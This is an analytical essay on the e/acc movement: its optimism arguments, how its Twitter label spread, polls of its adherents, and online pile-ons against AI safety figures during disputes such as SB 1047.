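A hypothetical bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and has lent out the rest, and its borrowers will eventually repay $95 million, so the bank is sound. Then a rumour spreads that it is failing, and all the depositors ask for their money at once. The bank has to sell its loans quickly for $70 million, which leaves it $20 million short, and it fails. If somebody had convinced the depositors that the bank was safe, they would have left their money in and it would have survived. In this case Verdon is right about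 both confidence and fear, but the loans also had to be good. If the borrowers had gone bankrupt, the depositors would still have lost money, only later, even if they had stayed calm.

Believing that a disaster is coming can make it less likely. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam and warns the town below that the dam will burst in the spring floods. The frightened council lowers the water and pays for repairs, and the dam holds. Confidence would not have closed the crack. The engineer may even be blamed for scaring everyone, because the flood never came. She did need some optimism, in the form of resolve to fix the dam, since nobody repairs a dam they think is past saving. But people would have drowned if she had predicted that the dam would hold.

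The hyperstition argument would work against warnings about AI only if AI risk were like the bank run, where fear itself causes most of the danger. Fear might cause some of it. Verdon worries that frightened voters will let governments and a few large companies control AI, which he considers a far likelier catastrophe than rogue machines. Language models also learn from what people write, so many stories about treacherous machines might teach a model to behave like one. Even then, the obvious remedy would be for developers to choose their training material carefully.

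Competition between AI companies also resembles a bank run, but the comparison doesn't help Verdon. Each company may hurry because it expects the others to, just as depositors withdraw their money because others are doing so. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Dodds that "competitive pressures and racing dynamics" would explain the major events in AI better than anyone's ideology. If so, companies need reassurance that their rivals will slow down too.

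Loss of control is more like the dam. Whether a powerful system does what its makers intended depends on how they built and tested it, and the public's mood cannot change that directly. Verdon has separate reasons for thinking such systems will stay under control. He expects customers to reject unreliable AI, compares the process to people breeding wolves into dogs, and says from experience that engineering matter at tiny scales is much harder than doomers imagine. These are proper arguments about the danger. Optimism won't help if they are wrong, and there is little need to worry about hyperstition if they are right.

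Verdon himself doesn't apply the argument consistently. He warned Fridman of a "dark" future in which a few people control AI, and said that thinking about hostile aliens was useful because it creates urgency. According to the argument's second step, both fears should make what is feared more likely. He presumably thinks these warnings will prompt people to act, as the engineer's did. He also praised satellites that warn of solar flares, and agreed that "anxiety is good". Each concession is sensible, but together they leave him objecting only to warnings that are false or that lead to bad policies. He would have to show, case by case, that warnings about AI are one or the other.

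If people predict a wonderful future out of a duty to be optimistic, because they think doing so helps, we also learn very little about the future from their predictions. Andreessen quotes a better version of the duty from the physicist David Deutsch, who says we must be optimistic because the future is "open, not predetermined", which makes us all responsible for it. Deutsch's duty is a matter of resolve, so the engineer at the dam fulfils it.

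### Contempt and the need for a counterweight

Klein's column appeared ten days after the manifesto. He called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism" because it combined a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's excitement about tomorrow. He agreed that regulators had been too hard on nuclear power and that the left sometimes undervalues individual achievement. But he noticed that Andreessen had ignored the enormous progress in solar, wind and batteries, perhaps because public policy had delivered much of it, and acknowledging that would mean praising people Andreessen did not see as heroes.

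Klein's main objection was that contempt turns people against growth. In the passage that New Savanna reproduces, he added that this had happened before, and that "Trust is the most essential technology of all." Anyone who wants to build a reactor needs permits, neighbours who don't sue and politicians who expect to survive the next election, and insulting these people is unlikely to speed up their cooperation. Grimes had told e/acc's founders much the same thing seven months earlier. The manifesto had also annoyed a likely ally, since The New Atlantis counts Klein among the leading advocates of "abundance", a movement for building more housing, clean energy and public works.

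Klein's column, though, offers little evidence for his prediction beyond the appeal to history. People dislike AI for many reasons, and most of those who do have probably never read Andreessen.

Asparouhova gives the best reply in The New Atlantis, arguing that the gloom in tech since the 2016 backlash needed a counterweight. Jezos described talented engineers who had come to hate themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". Asparouhova also finds the worry about AI historically strange. Drawing on the scholar Carlota Perez, she says that inventors usually champion a new technology while others worry about it, but some of AI's builders were worrying before it had done any demonstrable harm.

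Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) also put the manifesto in the context of a decade in which people had blamed tech for inequality, reckless disruption and misinformation. Hendrycks, who opposes e/acc, told Dodds that it was a response to effective altruists' moral judgements and a "balm" for well-paid researchers, who could see themselves as heroes in a cosmic story. He and Asparouhova largely agree about what the optimism did for engineers, but they disagree about whether the engineers' guilt was justified, and the optimism's effect on morale cannot settle that question.

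Verdon also used the counterweight defence, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted to "bring balance to the force" and that the best position is always "somewhere in the middle". This argument is more modest than the hyperstition argument, and stronger, but it implies that nobody should adopt e/acc's position as it stands. It is also hard to reconcile with telling people that acceleration is the only option. And a counterweight is useful only while the opposing view is dominant. In January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025) already described a "backlash to the backlash". A year later, Andreessen's firm reissued a 2023 conversation about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), and still presented it as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative".

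Klein and Asparouhova can both be right, because she is concerned with morale inside the industry and he with opinion outside it. The same Twitter post may cheer up an engineer at Google and infuriate a voter in Ohio. Asparouhova's own history partly supports Klein. She recalls a New York programmer who in 2013 offered a homeless man named Leo a choice between $100 and a laptop with three programming books and daily lessons. Leo chose the lessons and learned to code, but he was still homeless two years later. The offer was well meant but angered people, and Asparouhova uses it to show how the industry's optimism bred resentment.

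Her defence justifies the encouragement better than the contempt. A demoralised engineer could take heart from the anonymous "just build" post, which contains no insults. Andreessen could have praised rockets, reactors and vaccines just as warmly without including a section on the enemy.

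## The "e/acc" profile label and how people joined

An engineer encouraged by the "just build" post could immediately show support by adding "e/acc" after their name on Twitter, without anyone's approval. E/acc had no membership list, fees or officers, so people have used "joining" to mean several different things. They disagree about the movement's size partly because they count different things.

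### Wearing the label and sharing the beliefs

A person could add the label to a display name or biography, share the jokes, hold the beliefs, or act on them, and could do any one of these without the others.

Elon Musk praised Jezos's memes with a row of fire emojis, and Sam Altman jokingly sparred with Jezos, according to *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), the *Forbes* article that unmasked Verdon. Yet Musk and Altman had each signed one of the public warnings about AI issued in 2023.

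Other people held similar beliefs but never took the label. One LessWrong commenter opposed banning AI on principle, even at the risk of a major catastrophe, but described e/acc as an online cluster they weren't really part of. Many who did take the label probably didn't have to change their minds about anything. An article that Low (2023) posted calls e/acc's opposition to regulation "standard techno-libertarian gospel" and traces other ideas to older Silicon Valley subcultures.

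People who joined by acting on the beliefs are the hardest to identify, because the movement's main instruction was to keep building. Someone who already worked at a start-up could follow it by continuing to do their job.

### How the label spread

Verdon told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. The short "e/acc" tag suited that purpose well.

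People with "e/acc" in their display names show others the label whenever they post, without having to raise the subject as a campaigner with a leaflet would. For example, a programmer who uses Twitter mostly to ask about databases might get a helpful answer from a stranger called "Tom (e/acc)". He doesn't mention AI or politics, but she has now seen the label, and she might see it again the next day beside somebody's joke about airport queues.

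After a few weeks Maya has seen the label on a dozen accounts. She can't tell what share of tech Twitter that is, because people who haven't joined have no label to show, but people like her seem to be using it. She looks it up and finds that Andreessen and Tan use it too. She will probably never work with either man, but she can add the same label after her name.

Santiago Cortés thought this was part of the appeal. Many of the profiles she looked at belonged to well-connected Silicon Valley figures, but many more belonged to regular users who perhaps hoped to group themselves with "the protagonists of technocapitalism". Ruby Justice Thelot, a design and media theorist she quotes, compared using such labels to naming one's college in a bio, as students do.

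Adding the label has no downside for Maya, and she can delete it in seconds. Once it's there, strangers see "e/acc" whenever she answers a question, so she advertises the movement, as Tom did, without needing to know much about it. For an engineer whose colleagues worry about AI, the label might make lunches with them awkward.

She also acquires opponents. Thelot said that labels like this one let people say that "we have a common enemy", which for e/acc meant doomers and "safetycels". A common enemy is useful to people who agree on little else, and The Independent called e/acc "a deliberately fragmented philosophy" whose supporters saw no need to agree on every point and cared far more about what they were against. It also quoted a businessman who called e/acc "a cult". If someone says that to Maya, she may end up defending a movement she joined on a whim.

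There is little direct evidence for this sequence. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at The Gradient, a publication about AI research, told Santiago Cortés that he had noticed the label on more and more profiles during 2023. He said the people most aligned with e/acc tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. His account fits the story about Maya, but it can't show that anyone adopted the label because they had seen it on other people's profiles.

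### "Pronouns for tech people"

Santiago Cortés quotes two users who joked about the labels. One compared them to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders", a reference to the blogging site where many young people tried out new words for themselves, and the other called them "pronouns for tech people". The jokes were at the expense of anyone who had scoffed at a colleague's "she/her" and then put "e/acc" in the same place. Santiago Cortés thought the Tumblr girls had "the more revolutionary and radical pursuit of the two".

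The comparison with pronouns is useful because researchers have measured how pronoun lists spread. Tucker and Jones (2023) tracked Twitter biographies over several years, using active accounts whose owners gave a location in the United States. According to PsyPost, they found that pronoun lists were very rare until 2018, spread quickly until 2021 and then levelled off. The share of biographies with "she/her" rose by nearly 1,100% between 2017 and 2022. Words associated with left-wing politics were unusually common in the same biographies. A short profile label can therefore spread quickly and then level off, and it can hint at a person's politics without stating them.

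Unlike pronouns, which tell other people how to refer to someone, the "e/acc" label only declared an allegiance.

Tucker and Jones also note that people update their biographies about once a year on average. Someone who lost interest in e/acc might keep the label for months, so a count of labels could overstate how many people were still interested.

Santiago Cortés reported that by December 2023, e/acc had at least seven "forks or sub-labels." Someone who partly agreed with e/acc could modify the label instead of dropping it. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" shows how much disagreement the suffix could cover. His essay took the risk of extinction seriously, but Andreessen still recommended it. Mowshowitz suspected that the "acc" and Buterin's reputation were enough to win accelerationists' approval.

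A variant, "def/acc", became the name of a programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, promoted the programme on its podcast, even though the original name, "e/acc", mocked effective altruists.

Bashir doubted that so many labels would be useful for long. He said people could "just have opinions on things" without announcing that they were effective pragmatists.

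### What the people wearing it believed

Outsiders gave very different accounts of what the label meant. In July 2023, Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Effective Accelerationism,' The AI-Inspired Ideology?* (2023) said it indicated a belief that AI would become "an all-powerful being" able to fix most of humanity's problems. That November, Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) described the aim, for anyone who believes in AGI, as "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". A Canadian MP quoted on openparliament.ca wanted a yes or no on effective accelerationism, and described it as Andreessen and Yann LeCun's "mantra" that the industry should regulate itself. LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses fears of extinction, is an odd inclusion because he doesn't seem to expect the singularity that e/acc's founders wanted to bring about.

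In late November 2023 the AI researcher Daniel Eth ran a Twitter poll for people who identified as e/acc, mainly to find out how many favoured human extinction. About 11% did. A week later, Mowshowitz estimated that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to use the label held the view he attributed to Jezos. He was probably drawing on Eth's informal poll, but he wrote of "surveys", so he may have had another in mind as well.

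About 200 people chose the pro-extinction answer, and more than a thousand voted against extinction. If those 200 were 11% of voters, around 1,800 people voted, and several hundred may have chosen another answer. Excluding them would raise the pro-extinction share to a little under 17%, which may be how 11% became 15%. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought 200 was a lot of people. Mowshowitz pointed to the thousand who voted against extinction.

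The sample is large for a casual poll, but that doesn't help much when anyone who saw the poll could answer, whether or not they had ever used the label. Opponents could answer as if they were e/acc supporters and pick the most damning option, and actual supporters could pick it as a joke. The wording, on the other hand, may have reduced votes for that option. The e/acc organiser Rohan Pandey told The Independent that if machines replaced biological humans, it would be evolution and not "extinction". Someone who shared his view might have voted against extinction while accepting much of what Eth was trying to detect.

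The poll is too weak to give a reliable percentage. But even if all 200 were sincere, far more people rejected extinction, so Palladium's description was probably wrong about most people who used the label. Mowshowitz thought the majority hadn't properly thought such scenarios through, which is plausible for people who had joined by editing their profiles.

The New Atlantis reports that another informal poll of effective accelerationists found a roughly even split between left and right. This fits poorly with a LessWrong commenter's 2026 theory that e/acc was mainly a right-wing reaction against moralising progressives. However, the commenter was looking back after several technology investors had backed Trump, and the people who use the label may have changed since 2023.

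### Whether there was a movement to join

By 2026 the AI safety researcher Katja Grace had begun to doubt that e/acc amounted to much, and she described her doubts in "What is up with e/acc", published on LessWrong and her own blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She had been discussing with someone whom the makers of a planned documentary should interview for an e/acc perspective. She had also just watched *The AI Doc*, which gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist.

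Grace could think of very few notable e/acc supporters, and the three or so she had spoken to each had their own highly unorthodox views. At different times, e/acc seemed to her to mean hoping that AI would destroy us because it is better than us, and thinking that AI would be too ordinary or slow to be dangerous. People in AI safety widely accept the arguments she heard from its supporters, such as that AI could cure diseases and that technology has generally been good.

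She suspected that e/acc barely exists and that other people keep it going. In her view, opponents think about it a great deal because it upsets them. Journalists want somebody to set against AI safety, and an accelerationist is far more colourful than the sort of person she thought was the real opposition, such as a man at OpenAI who has heard a bit about AI risk, finds it annoying and hasn't yet thought about it. Trolls adopt the label because it makes them a good villain.

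Some of those who replied on LessWrong were supporters. One, who said Jezos had inspired them, knew quite a lot of e/acc people on X. This supporter thought the movement might seem non-existent because it was very decentralised, and its people didn't always use the label and sometimes had vastly different views.

Another commenter thought there were far more supporters than Grace supposed, since anyone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible will want its benefits soon. Someone objected that this would count every AI optimist as e/acc, including those who expect nothing like the founders' singularity. Much of this disagreement is about who counts as e/acc. People who want AI soon and aren't afraid of it make up a large part of the technology industry, but the number who accept the founders' physics may be tiny.

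One commenter replied with a compromise, dividing e/acc into camps. In this account, a few followers of Nick Land really wanted machines to replace humans. Some provocateurs had the moderate worry that fear of AI might do the same sort of damage as fear of nuclear power, but they called for acceleration at all costs because it made a better meme. The largest camp distrusted the rules that governments were proposing. The commenter was guessing at the sizes of these camps, but the guesses fit Eth's poll.

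Others thought that e/acc had existed and then died. One cited the end of large e/acc meet-ups in London, although similar but smaller ones continued under other names. Another suggested that e/acc died because its supporters had nothing to do that set them apart from anyone else in tech, except perhaps post on Twitter. Effective altruists, by comparison, can pledge a share of their income or change careers.

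Meet-ups are better evidence of commitment than profile labels, because attending one takes more effort than editing a profile. San Francisco had Pandey's gathering and the "Keep AI Open" nightclub party, though a packed nightclub is weaker evidence because some people may have come for the nightclub itself. The Independent also described hoodies printed with a stylised exponential curve, which cost money and are worn in public. The London report comes from a single commenter, who gave no dates or numbers. If it is right, people there stopped using the name before they stopped meeting.

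Grace's account fits 2026 better than 2023. Andreessen himself, not journalists, put the label in his profile, and Baker-White counted "several dozen" other prominent people in Silicon Valley who had begun to align themselves with e/acc. But press attention does seem to have helped. Verdon's following had grown from 50,000 to 67,100 by the time Santiago Cortés wrote, soon after *Forbes* named him. His allies also kept him in public view. For example, a16z, Andreessen's firm, published his 2026 debate with Buterin.

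### Why it grew in 2023

The label had existed since May 2022, but most of its growth seems to have come a year later. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, says e/acc "went viral" in the summer of 2023. Know Your Meme published its guide that July, and in November Palladium wrote that the label had recently become fashionable.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT more than six months before that summer. It could still have been a cause, because it made people enthusiastic about AI and led to public warnings that they could oppose. But if excitement about AI were the whole explanation, most recruits should have worked on AI, and Asparouhova says many didn't.

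She attributes the rush to resentment of the criticism tech has faced since 2016, but a grievance that old cannot by itself explain why it happened in one summer. She also writes in The New Atlantis that venture capital funding had more recently crashed from its peak, which made life much harder for founders and left AI as the industry's main source of cheer. Perhaps resentment had made some people ready to join, and ChatGPT prompted them to do so when they did.

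Investors may also have helped spread the label. Andreessen and Tan had it in their profiles by September 2023, and both help decide which start-ups get funded, so ambitious founders had a practical reason to copy them. But the summer surge came before "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and investors may have adopted the label because it was already popular. Knowing exactly when each investor adopted it would help show which came first.

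All of this could have happened to a movement with a much duller style, and progress studies offers a comparison. It grew from a 2019 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress". Its supporters also wanted faster innovation, had an admired founder on their side, and shared much the same frustrations, but their manner was scholarly. If far fewer people put "progress studies" than "e/acc" in their profiles in 2023, that would be some evidence for the effect of e/acc's jokes and insults, though not conclusive, because progress studies was never mainly about AI.

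A researcher with dated copies of profiles from 2022 to 2024, including both display names and biographies, could test these explanations using Tucker and Jones's method. If ChatGPT was the main cause, the label should have spread first among people who worked on AI, starting in the winter of 2022. If resentment was the main cause, the people who adopted the label should already have been complaining about tech's critics for years. If investors were the main cause, adoption should have jumped soon after Andreessen and Tan changed their own profiles, mostly among accounts that followed them.

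The effect of style would be the hardest to isolate. A researcher would have to compare people with similar jobs, opinions and investors in their feeds, only some of whom had seen e/acc's jokes, and check who later added the label. Even that might not isolate it, because people mostly see such jokes by following the accounts that post them, and they may have followed those accounts because they already agreed with e/acc.

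## Pile-ons against AI safety figures

A pile-on occurs when many accounts attack one person over a short time, with or without coordination. People who follow an account for its jokes can also reply to the people it jokes about. In December 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz complained of an "ad hominem internet war" against people who worry about AI, and he blamed e/acc for much of it. Several well-known people who share his concern have certainly faced hostility on Twitter, but it is much harder to show that it came from e/acc supporters.

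### What counts as a pile-on

Criticism addresses what somebody said or did, whether it comes from one person or a thousand. When one person mocks someone, the target has a single post to answer or ignore. In brigading, somebody organises a pile-on against a target, perhaps by posting a link in a private chat and asking everyone to reply. Threatening people means telling them that they will come to harm, and one threat is enough to justify calling the police.

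A pile-on may include threats, but it may also consist entirely of messages that would each pass as fair criticism. If an economist makes an arithmetic mistake and 3,000 strangers politely point it out, the experience is still horrible for the economist, even though nobody has been rude. The number of replies can therefore show that there was a pile-on, but not that anyone behaved badly.

### From one post to hundreds of replies

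A pile-on often begins with a quote-post. Suppose a researcher called Priya writes that companies should test their models before releasing them, and an account with 50,000 followers quotes her and adds "decel spotted". Even if only 0.2% of those followers each send one hostile reply, Priya receives 100 of them.

Some of the hundred may quote her too. If five of them do, and each has 10,000 followers, another 50,000 people could see the post, and at the same rate 100 more would reply. The real numbers would be smaller, because many of those followers would be the same people. Replies also count as engagement, so the feed may show the argument to people who follow none of these accounts.

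Nobody has to organise a pile-on. The senders see the same post at about the same time and have the same thought. A reply that takes 20 seconds to write feels to its author like a passing joke, but a target who spends 20 seconds reading each one needs more than half an hour to get through the first hundred. The target may well conclude that somebody planned it, since a hundred strangers making the same joke within an hour looks the same to the target whether or not they coordinated.

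ADL, the American anti-hate organisation, uses the term "stochastic harassment" for cases where influential accounts spread talking points that lead others to harass someone. It is stochastic, or random, because nobody can predict which followers will reply, though the owner of a large account can be fairly sure that some will. ADL argues that Twitter's moderators often miss such harassment because they look for individual accounts that break the rules, and the influential account may not have broken any.

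The ADL also writes of "weaponizing" talking points, which suggests that the influential person wants the abuse. The calculation about Priya is the same even if the person who quoted her only wanted a laugh. Still, someone who has seen this happen five times should expect it to happen again.

### Jezos and Dwarkesh Patel

By December 2023 the Beff Jezos account had 67,100 followers, so at the same invented rate one of his posts could draw 134 hostile replies to a target. That month Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and technologists on his podcast, offered to debate him. Jezos refused, and accused Patel of running a cryptocurrency grift and wanting to "pump shitcoins", which means talking up the price of worthless digital coins. Patel then offered to stream the debate live without a moderator, in case Jezos was worried about unfair treatment, but Jezos refused again.

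Mowshowitz, who told this story at the time, added that Jezos had previously been keen to appear on Patel's podcast, and wondered whether Jezos believed what he said about people he disagreed with.

This is a borderline case. The owner of the best-known e/acc account accused Patel of something close to fraud in front of a large audience, which is enough to start a pile-on. But Mowshowitz describes only an attack by one person, with no flood of replies from other accounts. Patel is also an interviewer and not really an AI safety figure, although the accusation about his finances did not answer his invitation.

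### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* appeared in Time in March 2023, a week after the pause letter. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could take decades and that people would get no second try. He wanted an international treaty to shut down the most advanced work and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres.

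Critics on Twitter pointed to the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's proposal and said he was calling for violence. He answered that he had been open about the proposal's downsides so that honest opponents could argue they were too great. "To pretend that calling for treaty and law is VIOLENCE!! is hysteria," he wrote, and he warned that describing his proposal this way might encourage actual terrorism.

Yudkowsky's critics had grounds to object, since enforcing a treaty with bombs may lead to war, and people who don't believe in the danger may think that risk too great. But the proposal became distorted as people repeated it. One LessWrong commenter feared that the public would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" and miss the international coalition. Even on LessWrong, another commenter criticised Yudkowsky for wanting nuclear strikes, then reread the essay and withdrew the claim.

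The ridicule seems to have influenced people on Yudkowsky's own side. Someone in a later discussion recalled being told that his mention of military force was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. The people who said so kept pointing to Twitter threads mocking it and treated the mockery as a measure of the damage, though opponents would presumably have mocked a milder essay too. Another commenter reported that the usual view inside one leading AI lab was that he came across as "an unhinged lunatic", but those employees may have got that impression from the essay and not from Twitter.

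None of these discussions names an e/acc account or counts the replies. E/acc supporters very probably joined in, but this is a guess based on their opinions of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky continued to say much the same things at greater length.

### Helen Toner after the board crisis

Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to quit, Altman came back, and Toner left the board. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, writes that Toner had quickly acquired a "less-than-flattering rap online". Robison quotes one attack, by Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering the benefits of AI.

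Toner denied the motive Khosla attributed to her. She wrote on X that the board had acted to protect its ability to supervise the company and was "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The worst treatment she described in her first interview came from an OpenAI lawyer, not from Twitter. She said the lawyer had tried to make her reverse the decision by telling her she would otherwise be breaching her legal duties.

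Months later, Helen Toner said publicly that Altman had withheld information from OpenAI's board, and an anonymous account on X accused her of "outright lying". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, wrote in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the post had received around 200,000 views and was wrong on every point. He was far more worried by an article in The Economist, in which two members of OpenAI's new board criticised Toner under their own names.

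The 200,000 views include people who scrolled past the post, so they don't measure hostile replies. Neither Robison nor Marcus connects the attacks on Toner with e/acc. Mowshowitz said that the argument on Twitter became much nastier in the weeks after the board crisis, and that e/acc supporters reliably misdescribed what had happened. This was his general impression, and he gave no figures for Toner. Khosla's post doesn't show that Khosla supported e/acc, though an e/acc supporter might have written something similar.

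### Hendrycks and Wiener in the fight over SB 1047

People with the e/acc label played a clearer part in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to take some steps to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs, was one of its three sponsoring organisations. The bill's opponents included Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z. In *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, Scott Alexander wrote that a16z's campaign was "confrontational, and dishonest" and got most of the attention on Twitter.

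Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July that Hendrycks might have a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched three days earlier and sold tools for checking the safety of AI models. The bill would have required audits, and Gray Swan looked well placed to supply what the auditors needed. Within a week, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it had no position on the bill and was not designing its products to meet its requirements. It described Hendrycks as an adviser.

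Hendrycks then announced on X that he would give up his investment and continue as an unpaid adviser (Fortune, 2024). Alexander valued the shares at about $20 million and said "trolls" had tried to use them to discredit Hendrycks.

This case had the most definite result of them all, but "trolls" is a poor description of Pirate Wires, whatever other people were posting. Alexander doesn't say who the trolls were or how many. The documented part is criticism, in a signed article about a real financial interest. Californians had as much right to know that a sponsor of an AI safety bill had shares in an AI safety company as Verdon's readers had to know that he ran an AI hardware company. Hendrycks answered the article about as thoroughly as anyone could, at great expense, and went on supporting the bill.

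Wiener told Lawfare, which covers law and national security, that some people at a16z were spreading fear by telling AI developers that the bill would send them to prison, a claim he called "absolutely false". *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which opposed the bill, replied that an earlier version did expose researchers to arrest for publishing open models, that Wiener had denied this, and that an amendment had since replaced prison with ruinous fines. The bill was changing while the two sides argued over its text, so a short post about prison could easily keep circulating after the clause that prompted it was gone.

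Much of the hostility on Twitter was about the bill itself. One online document sorts critical tweets by objection, with headings for harm to California's economy and difficulties for developers. Wiener has also attracted personal abuse, but Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener is embroiled in another false controversy over sex crime legislation* describes "a storm of trolls" who were angry about different bills, and traces the criticism to the far right. Counting every hateful reply to Wiener in 2024 as a response to AI legislation would therefore greatly overstate how many were.

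The governor vetoed the bill in September. Alexander attributed the veto mostly to wealthy opponents who had built up political favours over decades. He doubted that a16z was the most powerful of them, although it was vocal on Twitter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Monday 7 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". More than a hundred million people read his post within a day, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

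Others thought the whole thing was a stunt. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes the researcher Parker Thayer, who saw the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer had found that the accounts of well-known "doomers" shared Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that some of their funders had also invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, agreed and called it a "psy op" (psychological operation).

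Thayer may have concluded, as Priya was tempted to, that the sharing was planned. But people who fear AI follow one another, and many of them would have shared a post like Coxon's within minutes, unprompted. Early sharing is weak evidence of a plan because we should expect it either way. Shared funding is also expected in a field with few large donors.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a better case that Coxon's post was planned. He argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before working at either company and, with the group's support, had chosen when to speak. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) instead thought that Coxon was "totally unaware" of what was coming, and that his post spread because a year of startling news about AI had left people ready to be frightened.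 Coxon could have had sympathetic friends and still been surprised that a hundred million people read his post.

Musk and Thayer attacked Coxon's motives, but much of the attention he received was friendly. Dozens of members of Congress responded by calling for action. Ough names no e/acc accounts among the sceptics, and Musk had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

None of these five people's cases includes a documented crowd of e/acc accounts. The closest example is the campaign against SB 1047, in which Andreessen's firm and Tan acted openly and mostly argued about the bill. E/acc pile-ons may still have happened without being documented, since replies are tedious to save, people delete them, and targets have little reason to count them. But the movement is unusually easy to study because its members often put "e/acc" in their display names. Anyone with an archive of the replies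 to Yudkowsky in March 2023, or to Toner that November, could compare how common the label was among the senders with how common it was among people discussing AI on the same day.

### Twenty screenshots

The closest thing to a systematic record is a LessWrong post with 20 screenshots of people attacking AI safety on Twitter. The post acknowledges that many of the attacks were badly reasoned and that some were only insults, but says they were influential and "widely circulated among AI capabilities researchers", the people who make AI more powerful.

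When the collection appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that a typical machine-learning researcher would ever see these tweets, apart from those by Giada Pistilli and Talia Ringer. The others looked "closer to niche rationality/EA shitposting", that is, jokes among people who already followed the quarrel. The reader did not know whether a typical researcher would find fears about AI silly, but considered that a separate question.

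Neither of them had data on who saw which posts, but the doubter's explanation is more likely for most of them, because people see very different posts on Twitter. Someone who cares about AI safety follows others who care about it, sees the insults they quote to complain about, and can easily come to think that the whole profession is laughing.

The collection also does not show how common such attacks were, because its author picked posts for being hostile. One commenter said anybody could find similar posts about Mother Teresa or Princess Diana. Another thought that if these were typical, AI safety was being treated mildly by Twitter's standards. Some of the hostility also came from outside e/acc. In the same discussion, someone defended paying attention to the critics because a few were influential, citing the writer Venkatesh Rao and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

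### What abuse does to people who speak

Pile-ons matter mainly because they may stop people from saying things that others need to hear. Some evidence for this comes from scientists who spoke publicly about Covid. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 of them, many reached through organisations that put journalists in touch with experts. About 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15% had received death threats. Those who reported the most frequent trolling and personal attacks were the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media again.

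The sample was not random. Scientists who had been abused had more reason to respond, so the percentages are probably too high for scientists in general. This bias is less of a problem for the link between abuse and reluctance, which comes from comparing respondents with one another. But that link relies on what people said they would do, and some may have given more interviews anyway. The most reluctant scientists may not have answered the survey at all.

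The figures for Covid scientists also don't carry over directly to AI. A death threat is much more frightening than being called a decel. Many of the Covid scientists had never expected to be public figures, while Yudkowsky had been arguing with strangers online for about two decades. Most of the people in the cases above carried on with their work. When Toner left the board, she wrote that she would continue her work on AI policy and safety.

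However, looking only at famous people would miss self-censorship by less prominent researchers. Others notice when a well-known campaigner gives up, but if a graduate student sees what happened to Priya and deletes a draft, nobody else finds out, including the people who sent Priya the replies. Measuring this would require asking a broad sample of AI researchers what they had decided not to post, and why.

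### Whether mockery is fair speech against power

E/acc supporters have a respectable defence of all this, which is that they are making fun of people who want power over their industry. Spelled out, it goes:

1. People who campaign for AI regulation are seeking power over an industry.
2. Mocking people who seek power is fair speech.
3. A pile-on is only a lot of people doing that at once.
4. So pile-ons against people who campaign for AI regulation are fair speech.

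Several people in this section held or sought power over AI development. Wiener writes laws, Toner had a vote on whether Altman kept his job, and Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down an entire field of research by force. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the bill would let "unelected bureaucrats" set vague safety guidelines and would hold developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. If he was right, developers had good reason to be angry.

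Not everyone targeted in these pile-ons is seeking power. Patel wanted to host a debate. Coxon gave up whatever power he had when he resigned, reportedly two months before he would have received his shares. E/acc's own patrons also seek power over AI. Andreessen and Tan, for example, got the California policy they wanted.

The second step holds for mockery, which has long been a good way to annoy powerful people, but it doesn't excuse everything else in the same thread. Telling developers that they will go to prison is a factual claim, and so is calling someone a grifter. Anyone who makes such claims owes the audience some evidence, however important the target is.

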